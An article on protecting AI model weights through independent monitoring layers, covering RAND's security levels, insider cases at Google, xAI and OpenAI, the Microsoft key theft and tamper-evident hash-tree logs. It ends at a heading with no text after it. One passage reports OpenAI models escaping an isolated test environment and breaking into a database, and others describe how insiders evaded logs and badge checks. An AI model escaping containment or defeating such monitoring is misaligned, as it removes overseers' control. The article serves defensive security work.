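# Independent layered monitoring of access to AI model weights

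## Model weights, the ways they can be taken, and the layers that watch them

Independent layered monitoring is a way to protect an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. The developer monitors access to the weights through several safeguards, such as logs, permission rules and guarded doors, each with its own staff and equipment. An attacker who takes over one safeguard should then still trigger another.

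Weights are worth guarding because they cost a great deal to produce and little to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A stolen copy also lets its holder escape supervision. The developer can screen what customers ask over the internet, but it can't see what a thief does on their own machines, and further training can remove the model's learned refusals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks defending weights against top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

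The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which helps the defender because a thief usually has to move a lot of data, either over a network or out of the building on a storage device. By contrast, an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, the plan for how its parts connect.

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). RAND had already counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The two sources presumably differ over whether a leak is a theft. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none have happened, because many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that most of the attacks they knew of by the best-equipped states had never become public.

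### Where the copies are and who can reach them

A developer holds many copies of a model's weights. RAND considers five settings: training, the research environment where staff study and adjust trained models, internal deployment for the company's own use, the public service that answers customers, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model itself. In the public service, each inference server (a machine that runs the model to answer users) needs all or part of the weights in its memory. Many of these servers are in a partner's data centre. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, one developer says that Microsoft is its technology partner and that other companies get access only through an API, an interface that takes in questions and returns answers.

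Thieves can also take copies that nobody planned to keep, such as old backups, checkpoints left over from training, or a file that a researcher duplicated temporarily and forgot. RAND treats these copies as a separate attack vector because a thief who finds one bypasses the safeguards around the original. Its precedents come from outside AI. Attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less protected environment, and a laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held records on 17.5 million people.

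The number of people with access is also larger than an outsider might guess. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, put it in the hundreds even at the most careful labs, in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Nevo argues for cutting that number by calculating the risk of a leak. If 50 employees can read the full weights and the chief executive is 98% sure of each, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the chance of a leak is almost two in three. The 98% is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99.9% per person, the risk is about 5% with 50 people and 26% with 300.

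A list of authorised users can also omit the people whose access matters most. RAND's interviewees described "break glass" access, emergency powers designed to bypass the ordinary defences. These powers let someone in operations or the legal department reach, for instance, every encryption key.

### Theft and misuse

Theft means taking a copy of the weights out of the systems where it should stay. A model can also be misused without its weights leaving those systems, when an authorised person, or someone who has taken over that person's account, runs or alters it for a forbidden purpose. RAND's report covers theft but not misuse of legitimate interfaces.

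Misuse is harder to dismiss now that companies work internally with models the public has never seen. Researchers who evaluate models often use "helpful-only" versions without the public guardrails. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how an insider could get a model to hand its weights to a foreign government, or could remove its safety filters and direct it to mount a large cyberattack. It also reports a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models, running without guardrails in a security test, escaped an isolated environment and broke into a database at the company Hugging Face. A monitoring scheme must therefore account for both employees and software that acts under their permissions.

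Detecting the removal of weights takes different tools from detecting their misuse. Moving terabytes leaves evidence at the boundary, such as a long transfer or a missing drive, but misuse shows up only in records of what people ran and what they changed. A network cable meter, however well protected, will not detect an engineer who turns off a safety filter and types a hundred questions.

### Logs, access controls and physical safeguards

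An audit log records who opened what and when. Apart from any deterrent effect on staff who know about it, it can help prevent theft only if a person or a program reads it in time. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists signs of an insider attack on a model registry, the store where a company keeps its finished models. They include downloads far larger than routine look-ups need, unauthorized promotion of a test model to production, and heavy reading from the registry just before a comparable burst of outbound traffic. The last is the most useful because different instruments can measure the reading and the traffic. The security team usually reads the logs, but the engineers who run the servers or the cloud account often decide what the logs contain and how long the company keeps them.

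Access controls block actions. They include hardware security keys, lists of who may open a file, rules requiring a second person to approve a change, and interfaces that return a model's answers but never its weights. They also generate records, such as logs of refused requests. Their weakness is that they allow permitted requests even when the person making them has bad motives. An identity or infrastructure team normally runs them.

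Guards, locked racks and searches stop people from carrying off a drive or plugging a device into a server, while cameras and door records only show afterwards who was there. None of these measures catches a copy that leaves over the network. A facilities department, a security contractor or, in rented space, the data centre's owner typically runs them. Renting can make the monitoring slightly more independent, because an insider at the developer cannot easily edit the landlord's door records. But it also gives the developer less control, and for protection against insiders RAND wants the developer or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to handle physical security. Physical security equipment can also give intruders a way into the network. Intruders once gained access to hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras and, in some cases, to the internal networks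 of the businesses that used them.

### How one account can defeat two layers

Suppose a single cloud administrator's account can edit both the list of people who may read the weights and the settings of the log that records each reading. Whoever controls the account can add a name to the list, copy the weights, remove the name and set the system to discard the log. The list and the log would be counted as two layers of protection, but an attacker needs only this one account to get past both.

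Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at a New York maker of wireless equipment, did something close to this in December 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, Sharp used his administrative access to download gigabytes of company data, changed the log retention policies to hide it, and renamed session files so that coworkers would appear responsible. He then joined the team repairing the damage while posing as an anonymous hacker and demanding about $1.9 million from the company. Sharp had used a commercial service to mask his internet address, but an outage at his home exposed it, according to an earlier Department of Justice release. The U.S. Secret Service (2023) describes a second case, in which a cloud engineer fired by a bank ran a script to delete its logs and opened sessions in colleagues' names. Neither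 victim was an AI company, but the same technique could work at any firm whose administrators also keep its records.

Security standards already address the problem. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, includes a control on separation of duties. Its text, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, says that staff who administer access should not also administer audit. Another control, in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires organisations to protect logs and logging tools from tampering and to send an alert when they detect it. NIST's standard for government contractors also includes the separation rule, as CSF Tools' *Separation of Duties* shows. RAND asks developers to adopt that standard's measures once they need protection from insiders. Separating the jobs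 is only part of the remedy, because if both teams' systems run inside one cloud account, the owner of that account still controls both.

### The design goal

Independent layered monitoring aims to keep at least one working detector on every route to theft or misuse, even after any single layer is compromised. A layer is compromised if an attacker controls it, has switched it off or can feed it false data. A detector counts as working only if its alarm reaches someone outside the attacker's control.

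The hardest part is covering every route with independent layers. If someone copies the weights from central storage over the network, both the storage log and the traffic meter can record it. If the security team holds the log and a separate group runs the meter, one still works when the other is compromised. But a forgotten backup in a partner's data centre may be covered only by the partner's own log, so one corrupt administrator there could defeat the monitoring, however well the developer protects the main copy. RAND makes the same point about spending, noting that more money for defences against malicious code does not make up for a gap in physical security or staff vetting.

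Ordinary defence in depth requires only several obstacles, so that if one fails, another may hold. A password, a firewall and an encrypted disk meet that requirement, but if all three report to the same log, an intruder who controls the log can get past them one at a time without anyone noticing. Conversely, a scheme can fully meet the detection goal and still lose the weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. An alarm saves the weights only if the copying takes longer than the response, so the scheme also needs obstacles to slow the copying.

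RAND's report describes a related idea, the "independent security layer", meaning a layer that its designers believe would stay secure even if attackers had completely undermined all the others. Reviewers test each such layer alone and count the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. This definition is stricter than the single-compromise goal because it assumes that every other layer has been undermined, but it does not specify whether a layer detects anything, or on which routes.

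### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND based its framework on interviews with 32 experts in government, the security industry and AI companies, and on records of past attacks. The framework lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from deceptive emails to military takeover of a data centre, and five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5. The experts judged how likely each class was to succeed with each vector. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state might have more than an 80% chance. These figures are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones.

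Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Logs | Access controls | Physical safeguards | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Which account opened the weights, and when | Roles with minimal privileges; multifactor login | A cloud provider's guarded data centre | None required |
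| SL2 | Professional opportunists | All sensitive actions, in a store that allows no edits | Hardware security keys; weights only on servers | Guards; a log of visitors | None required |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Human sampling and automatic anomaly detection | Restricted interfaces; two approvals for sensitive code | Two locked or staffed barriers on every path; regular sweeps | 2 |
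| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware that prevents editing | Hardware limits on the rate of output | No entry for one person, or even two, without further approval | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | As at SL4 | A fully isolated network, or purpose-built secure hardware | Armed guards; nobody works on the system alone | 8 |

The levels address insider threats only from SL3 up, so a company at SL2 may keep good logs but have no plan for misuse by the person who administers them. Higher levels call for more independent layers because stronger attackers hold more zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. RAND gives no calculation for the figures two, four and eight. Some of its experts thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable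 states. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024 and presented the levels as a means of calibration, not as a standard.

When RAND published the report, it urged developers to begin with more modest steps, such as centralising all copies on a few monitored systems, authorizing fewer people, hardening the interfaces to the weights and investing in redundancy. It considered these steps feasible within a year but not yet widely implemented anywhere. At SL3, the report suggests caps of 100 people who may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 who may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 who may make copies. Some experts wanted totals in the low tens, while others called such caps needless or unworkable. Restricted interfaces ease this conflict because most staff need only results from the weights. Centralising leaves fewer routes to watch but gives each remaining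 administrator more power, so it helps only if people other than those administrators control the logs.

A later RAND report applies the same attacker classes to the theft of algorithmic insights, and the 2026 control sets are designed to meet SL3 and SL5. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer promises measures based on RAND's recommendations that will make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and eventually for states. The assessment gave this promise a zero for quantitative security thresholds because it contained no number that anyone could check.

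## Insider cases at Google, xAI and OpenAI: what each layer recorded

Nobody has publicly proved that an insider stole a model's weights, so the closest evidence of how monitoring layers perform comes from insiders accused of taking other secrets from AI developers. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI supercomputers. xAI has sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he copied confidential files. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, with hiding a recording device in a conference room. The claims against Li and Alfozan have not been proved.

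These cases are relevant to weights because all three men were trusted engineers, and a developer would also use the safeguards around them (transfer logs, badge readers, cameras) to guard weights. A theft of weights should be easier to spot than a theft of documents, because weights are much larger and fewer people, perhaps a few hundred, can reach them. But the cases probably make the safeguards look more effective than they are, because the companies eventually noticed all three insiders and nobody can study the thefts that went unnoticed.

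### Google's safeguards

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes most of the usual layers as already in place at Google. Guards covered the campus, cameras watched most building entrances, and employees had to scan a badge to get in. On the network, Google identified each device, required two-factor login and logged file transfers, including those to cloud storage. Data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving a network, monitored some of the transfers. Google also automatically limited network access for employees travelling to certain countries, including China.

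Google had built a system to compare one layer with another. It collected badge scans, login records and login IP addresses in one database, which automated tools and human analysts checked regularly. If someone used an employee's account from an IP address in one place while the employee's badge opened a door in another, the system was supposed to produce an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team.

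The limits on who could read the documents may have been weaker. Prosecutors said that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose jobs involved them. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers replied that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue and that some had no confidentiality notice. The lawyers had reason to stress this because they wanted to show that Google had not protected its secrets properly. But if they were right, a log of who opened those documents would have been almost useless for finding a thief.

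### A year of copying

Ding uploaded confidential material to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The government's count of the files grew from more than 500 in the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) to more than 1,000 in the later indictment. The total given at trial was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

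Ding copied the contents of documents instead of the original files. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details, such as the author and original folder, that the company's monitoring software used to recognise confidential material. The Wire China, a news outlet that covered the trial, also reports that Google gave the volume of activity it records as another explanation. One Google system records about 3 trillion data points on employees' activity each day, and the software that tracks uploads and downloads records about six million events.

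Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day. If each file counted as one event and the day was typical, those uploads made up about one event in 46,500. A rule that wrongly flagged only one event in 10,000 would give the security team 600 false alarms a day. Volume is only a partial excuse, though, because a burst of 129 uploads to a personal account may well be unusual for one engineer, and software can compare people with their own past behaviour.

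### December 2023: an alarm and a missed contradiction

By late 2023 Ding had founded a startup in China and was travelling there to raise money for it. Around 2 December, while in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. According to The Wire China, there were 66 files. Some contained information about Google employees, which made the security team suspect that Ding was planning to change jobs and recruit colleagues.

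Google investigator Bradley Fuller questioned Ding by video on 8 December, at 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all the Google material he held, and Fuller closed the case.

Ding had also given his badge to an intern, who scanned it at the California office on 4, 6 and 8 December. On the day of the interview, Google had four pieces of evidence about where Ding was.

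| Evidence | What it indicated on 8 December 2023 |
|---|---|
| Badge scan | Ding had entered the office in California |
| Entrance camera | Another employee had scanned Ding's badge |
| IP address of Ding's laptop | Ding was in China |
| Video interview | Ding was in a dark room, probably not at the office |

The badge reader was the only compromised layer, and giving it a false scan took no technical skill. Google had a rule for this kind of mismatch between badge and IP address but did not flag it, possibly because such mismatches had become routine. The intern told the court that it was not uncommon for employees to scan badges for one another after Google began requiring them to return to the office.

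Ding downloaded the stolen material from his personal account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. By then the inquiry had closed, and he had signed the statement that every copy was gone. Google hosted the personal account, but the safeguards described above covered the company's own network and work devices.

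### The tip that exposed Ding

Google learned of the earlier copying through an outside tip. On about 29 December, somebody told the company that Ding had presented himself as the head of a startup at an investor conference in Beijing. The Wire China reports that security staff suspended his access within about an hour. They then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. They also reviewed the entrance footage, which showed another employee using his badge.

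By then the first upload was 19 months old. Google had the evidence in its logs throughout, and an investigator had been given a reason to look for it on 8 December. A search of Ding's past transfers that day would probably have found what the same search found on the 29th. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". That seems a fair description of the follow-up but too harsh for the software, which detected the December uploads within six days.

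The response to the tip also left Ding time to delete files. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted thousands of the copied files from his work laptop. Google locked the laptop about half an hour later. Google's activity logs had recorded the deletions, so they did little to help him. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

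### What the courts decided about Ding

On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place. He ruled that the evidence could not show that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. By 19 October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

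The jury found that the government had failed to prove 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets, according to a defence motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). Ding's lawyers accepted that he had copied the material, which they called personal notes, but disputed whether it was secret and what he meant to do with it. These disputes affect how serious the crime was but have little bearing on the evidence about monitoring.

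### xAI: allegedly deleted logs

xAI's complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) summarises, alleges that Li, an engineer, copied trade secrets to his own devices on 25 July 2025. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying during a routine review of its security software's logs on 11 August, 17 days after the copying allegedly took place and two weeks after Li resigned.

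The complaint also accuses Li of trying to hide what he had done by deleting his browser history and system logs and renaming files, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. If this is true, the logs that Li deleted were not the only ones. The security software most likely kept its records somewhere he could not edit, though the complaint as reported does not say so. Nickolas Sharp, by contrast, could change his employer's log settings. Developers can also build logs that make deletions detectable, so that they do not have to rely on a second copy that the insider overlooked.

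xAI alleges that it has further evidence from Li himself. It says that he admitted the theft in a handwritten note during meetings on 14 and 15 August, with a criminal defence lawyer present. He later handed over devices for inspection. But xAI says that he had changed the password to an account holding some of the material on 11 August, the day it discovered the copying, and that it also found accounts he had not disclosed. Whatever the truth of this, it illustrates how little a company can do once copies are on equipment it doesn't control. From then on it depends on the suspect's cooperation or on a court.

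xAI did go to court. On 2 September 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered Li to surrender his personal devices and accounts temporarily, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). She also barred him from generative AI work at any competitor until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted. Lin found xAI's evidence strong enough for a temporary order, which is not a finding that Li stole anything. His lawyer conceded that the court would issue an order but worried that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself in a criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

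xAI has done worse against OpenAI, which it sued separately over the recruitment of its staff. Lin ruled for OpenAI a second time in June 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. That ruling was about OpenAI's conduct, and it does not settle whether Li took xAI's files.

### OpenAI: a recording device in a conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI discovered a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The device was thumb-sized and had a microphone, according to The News' *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*. Investigators believe Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, installed it about two days earlier. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI fired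 him and said it had no indication so far that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, though the FBI was still investigating.

Alfozan was not authorised to enter the room, according to prosecutors. If they are right that he planted the device, the restriction did not keep him out. The room had no security camera at the time. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded him near the room almost a dozen times in September. Walking past a meeting room is normal for someone who works in the building, so this footage was useful only once OpenAI had found the device and had a place and a date to check.

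The complaint says that Alfozan had enquired about building addresses, meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and planned to install more devices. On 5 October security staff also found an unattended bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). OpenAI says that its own AI models helped it understand the device and identify the employee who planted it. This sped up the investigation, but only after someone had found the device.

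A network monitor might never have found the device. Prosecutors say someone using a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's spouse asked how to build a continuous audio recorder and encrypt its memory card. A recorder that stores sound on a card sends nothing over the network until somebody collects it. A physical search, such as the regular sweeps in RAND's SL3, is the safeguard that fits this threat. The device could not have copied any weights, but prosecutors say meetings in the room often covered confidential research. A thief could learn from such talk how a model works or who has access to it.

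### Comparing separate records

Most of what the three engineers did, or allegedly did, looked ordinary in any single record. Ding opened documents he had permission to read, and his badge opened the right door on working days. Alfozan walked along corridors in his own workplace. Access logs mainly show whether a person had permission, which insiders usually have.

An analyst can compare two records to find a problem that neither would show alone. A login from China is usually innocent, because employees travel, and a badge scan in California is usually innocent too. But if both belong to one person on the same morning, someone else is using the badge or the account, or the location data is wrong. The analyst can often find out which with a phone call or a few minutes of video, without knowing anything about the person's motives.

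Such comparisons would probably work better for weights than they did for Google's documents, because fewer people need checking. If lent badges and faulty location data caused one false mismatch per employee every 100 days, a company checking 160,000 employees would get 1,600 false alarms a day, and its analysts would soon stop reading them. If it checked only the 300 people who can reach the weights, it would get three a day. The mismatch rate is hypothetical, but the ratio between the two workloads doesn't depend on it.

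The comparison also has to be independent of the people it covers. Google gathered its badge and login records in one database, which made them easy to compare but also meant that anyone able to alter the database could make the records agree. It would be safer for the facilities team to keep the original badge records, the security team to keep the original login records, and a third group to compare copies. An insider would then have to falsify both sets consistently. Ding falsified one with an intern's help, and the entrance camera still recorded it.

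Detection was also slow. xAI says it took 17 days to notice the copying, and Google took 19 months. A thief could move an illustrative two terabytes of weights in 17 days at about 11 megabits per second, which many home internet connections can match, or in 19 months at 0.3 megabits per second. Logs reviewed at that pace can help convict a thief, but they are unlikely to stop the weights from leaving. To stop them, a developer needs controls that act before or during the copying, such as a second person's approval or a limit on outgoing data.

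## Logs that an intruder cannot quietly change: the 2023 Microsoft key theft and Certificate Transparency

A log helps investigators only if it recorded the relevant events, still exists and has not been changed. When hackers stole emails from Microsoft's customers in 2023, Microsoft had never collected some of the logs that investigators wanted and no longer had others. Nickolas Sharp, the developer at the wireless equipment maker, showed that an administrator can also interfere with logs that do exist. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, makes such interference detectable. An AI developer could use the same method for its records of who opened a model's weights.

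### The stolen signing key

In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, links the group to the Chinese government in the fullest public account of the intrusion, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It kept access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

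Storm-0558 opened mailboxes without passwords by forging login tokens. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a short digital statement of who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could write tokens in other people's names with genuine signatures. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but the mail software did not check which kind of account a key was for. With the key and this flaw, the group could open essentially any Exchange Online account.

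Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced its consumer keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a large outage linked to the procedure. Nobody received an automatic alert that an old key was still active.

Checking signatures could not expose the forged tokens, but checking the tokens against a record of those Microsoft had issued could have. Google told the Board that, as far as possible, it relies on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them. A forged token then fails even if its signature is valid, because it is not in the database. Microsoft's system accepted tokens that it had never issued. The Board concluded that an alert for forged tokens would probably have let Microsoft stop or detect the intrusion on its own.

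### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security team saw unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023. The next day it received several alerts from a custom rule it called "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule checked MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. Over three years the department's analysts had worked out which applications normally opened its mailboxes and how they behaved, and had written rules to flag anything different.

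The alerts were easy to dismiss because the activity could have been normal and the rule had produced false alarms before. The team rated the event as only moderately serious, but it investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. On 8 December 2023, Google's investigator had arguably stronger evidence about Linwei Ding but closed the case.

Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. It took ten days to discover that they were forging tokens with Microsoft's own key. In the meantime, British investigators followed Microsoft's early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices, which were not involved in the attack.

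The State Department detected the attack because its log recorded a later step than the one the hackers had compromised. They could forge proof of identity, but they still had to open mailboxes, and opening a mailbox created a log entry. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) imitated the attack and judged that the group could not have avoided creating those entries. The login system and the mail log were only partly independent, since Microsoft ran both. But a forged token gave the hackers no evident power to edit the log, and the people who wrote and read the alert worked for the State Department.

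### The logs that investigators lacked

The State Department had the mail-access log because it paid for Microsoft's premium auditing service. Few other victims did, if any.

| Record | Why investigators could not use it | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mail-access log for customers on cheaper plans | Microsoft had not collected it | What the hackers read before anyone noticed |
| Logs kept for the standard 30 days | Older entries had expired | Whether the intrusion began before 15 May |
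| Logs that might show the key leaving Microsoft | Microsoft had none | How and when the hackers got the key |

The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it had also been breached. Microsoft then turned on the premium log for the department, but the log recorded only later activity. Microsoft first dated the theft of the department's data to 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed access from 6 June. British investigators could not check Microsoft's account of earlier activity either, because the British victims also lacked the premium logs.

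The most serious gap concerned how the key was stolen. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who took the key when Microsoft created it and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023, Microsoft said in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a snapshot of the computer's memory, with the key in it. In its account, an employee moved the snapshot to a less protected network, and the hackers reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft added that its log retention policies had left it without specific evidence of the theft.

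It had no such snapshot either. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that the account was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024. It still thinks the key left the secure environment through some operational error. That may be right, since Storm-0558 had access to Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, but Microsoft has no direct evidence linking that intrusion to the one in 2023. The Board stressed that losing a key is much worse when the company doesn't know how it happened, because the company cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness that exposed it.

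If a developer without adequate logs had its weights stolen, it would face the same uncertainty and have fewer remedies, because nobody can revoke a copy of a model. Microsoft, by contrast, could revoke the key, which stopped the forged tokens from working. Revocation also helped the investigation, because any later use of the key had to come from the hackers.

### What Microsoft has changed

According to Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, the company opened the mail-access log and more than 30 other types of log data to customers on its standard plan, and raised that plan's default retention period from 90 to 180 days. In its 2024 report, the Board recommended that all cloud companies keep such logs for at least six months at no extra charge. CISA has since published the *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook*, which explains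 how to use the new records.

Microsoft also now keeps its internal logs for longer. By September 2024 it was keeping the security logs of its identity systems for two years, long enough to cover the whole life of its current signing keys, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024). In April 2025 Microsoft reported that it stored its token-signing keys in dedicated security hardware and had moved the consumer signing service to protected virtual machines. Its logging changes were still incomplete in November 2025, when 72% of its services followed the standard log format and six of the seven main categories of log met the minimum retention period, according to Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*. These figures don't show how sensitive the remaining services are.

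By July 2026 Microsoft had more than 350 automatic detection rules, over 100 of them new that year. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) says that the newer rules look for departures from normal behaviour, while older ones looked for the known signatures of attacks. "Big Yellow Taxi" also looked for departures from normal behaviour. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the wider programme's security objectives as achieved, three as nearly complete and twelve as well advanced.

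### How a tamper-evident log works

Keeping more logs for longer does not protect them from an administrator who can edit them. One remedy comes from the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, which are signed by organisations called certification authorities. If an authority makes a mistake or loses control of its key, a stranger can get a certificate for a bank's website. Browsers will accept it because the signature is genuine, much as Microsoft's systems accepted Storm-0558's tokens.

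Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where a website's owner can look for any that it didn't request. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify how the logs work in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* and point out that the method suits any kind of data. The logs can't prevent a certificate authority from issuing a bad certificate, but they let others discover it.

The method relies on hash functions, which turn any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces hashes of 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a slight change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the data.

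The log's operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. With eight entries the result is a tree with three levels above the entry hashes:

```
                      Root
                 /            \
           H1234                H5678
          /     \              /     \
       H12       H34        H56       H78
       / \       / \        / \       / \
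     H1   H2   H3   H4    H5   H6   H7   H8
```

Here H3 is the hash of entry 3, H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 together, and so on. In the notation of Laurie and colleagues, where || means "followed by":

- hash of an entry = HASH(0x00 || entry)
- hash of a pair = HASH(0x01 || left || right)

The different first bytes stop a cheat from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Suppose entry 3 records that an engineer copied a model, and an insider rewrites that entry. H3 changes, which changes H34, H1234 and the root. The root therefore fixes the contents and order of the whole log in 32 bytes. The operator regularly publishes the root, also called the tree head, with a digital signature, so it cannot later deny having published that version.

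**Proof that an entry is in the log.** A reader who holds entry 3 and the signed root can check one against the other without seeing any other entry. The operator supplies three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The reader then

1. hashes entry 3 to get H3,
2. combines H3 with H4 to get H34,
3. combines H12 with H34 to get H1234,
4. combines H1234 with H5678 and compares the result with the signed root.

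If they match, the log contains entry 3 exactly as the reader has it. The proof grows slowly because each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* states that the proof's length is proportional to the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

**Proof that a newer log extends an older one.** Suppose the reader saved the signed root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of H1234 and H56. After two more entries, the operator supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The reader combines H1234 with H56 and checks that the result matches the saved root. The reader then combines H56 with H78 to get H5678, combines H1234 with H5678, and checks that the result matches the new root. Both checks use the same H1234 and H56, so the first six entries cannot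 have changed. For a log of n entries, this proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, or 21 for a million entries.

If nobody has saved an old root, an operator can alter an entry, recalculate the tree and sign the new root without being detected. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* therefore tells readers to keep copies of tree heads and advises operators to share them widely. It also warns that an operator could alter an entry without changing the hashes, which a reader who skips the inclusion proof would not notice.

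Ordinary write-once storage, which RAND recommends from SL2 upwards, stops people from editing records, but outsiders have to trust whoever administers it. A hash tree can't stop anyone from editing or destroying a record, but anybody with an old root can detect the change. A developer can get both protections by keeping the hash tree on write-once storage.

### Different histories for different readers

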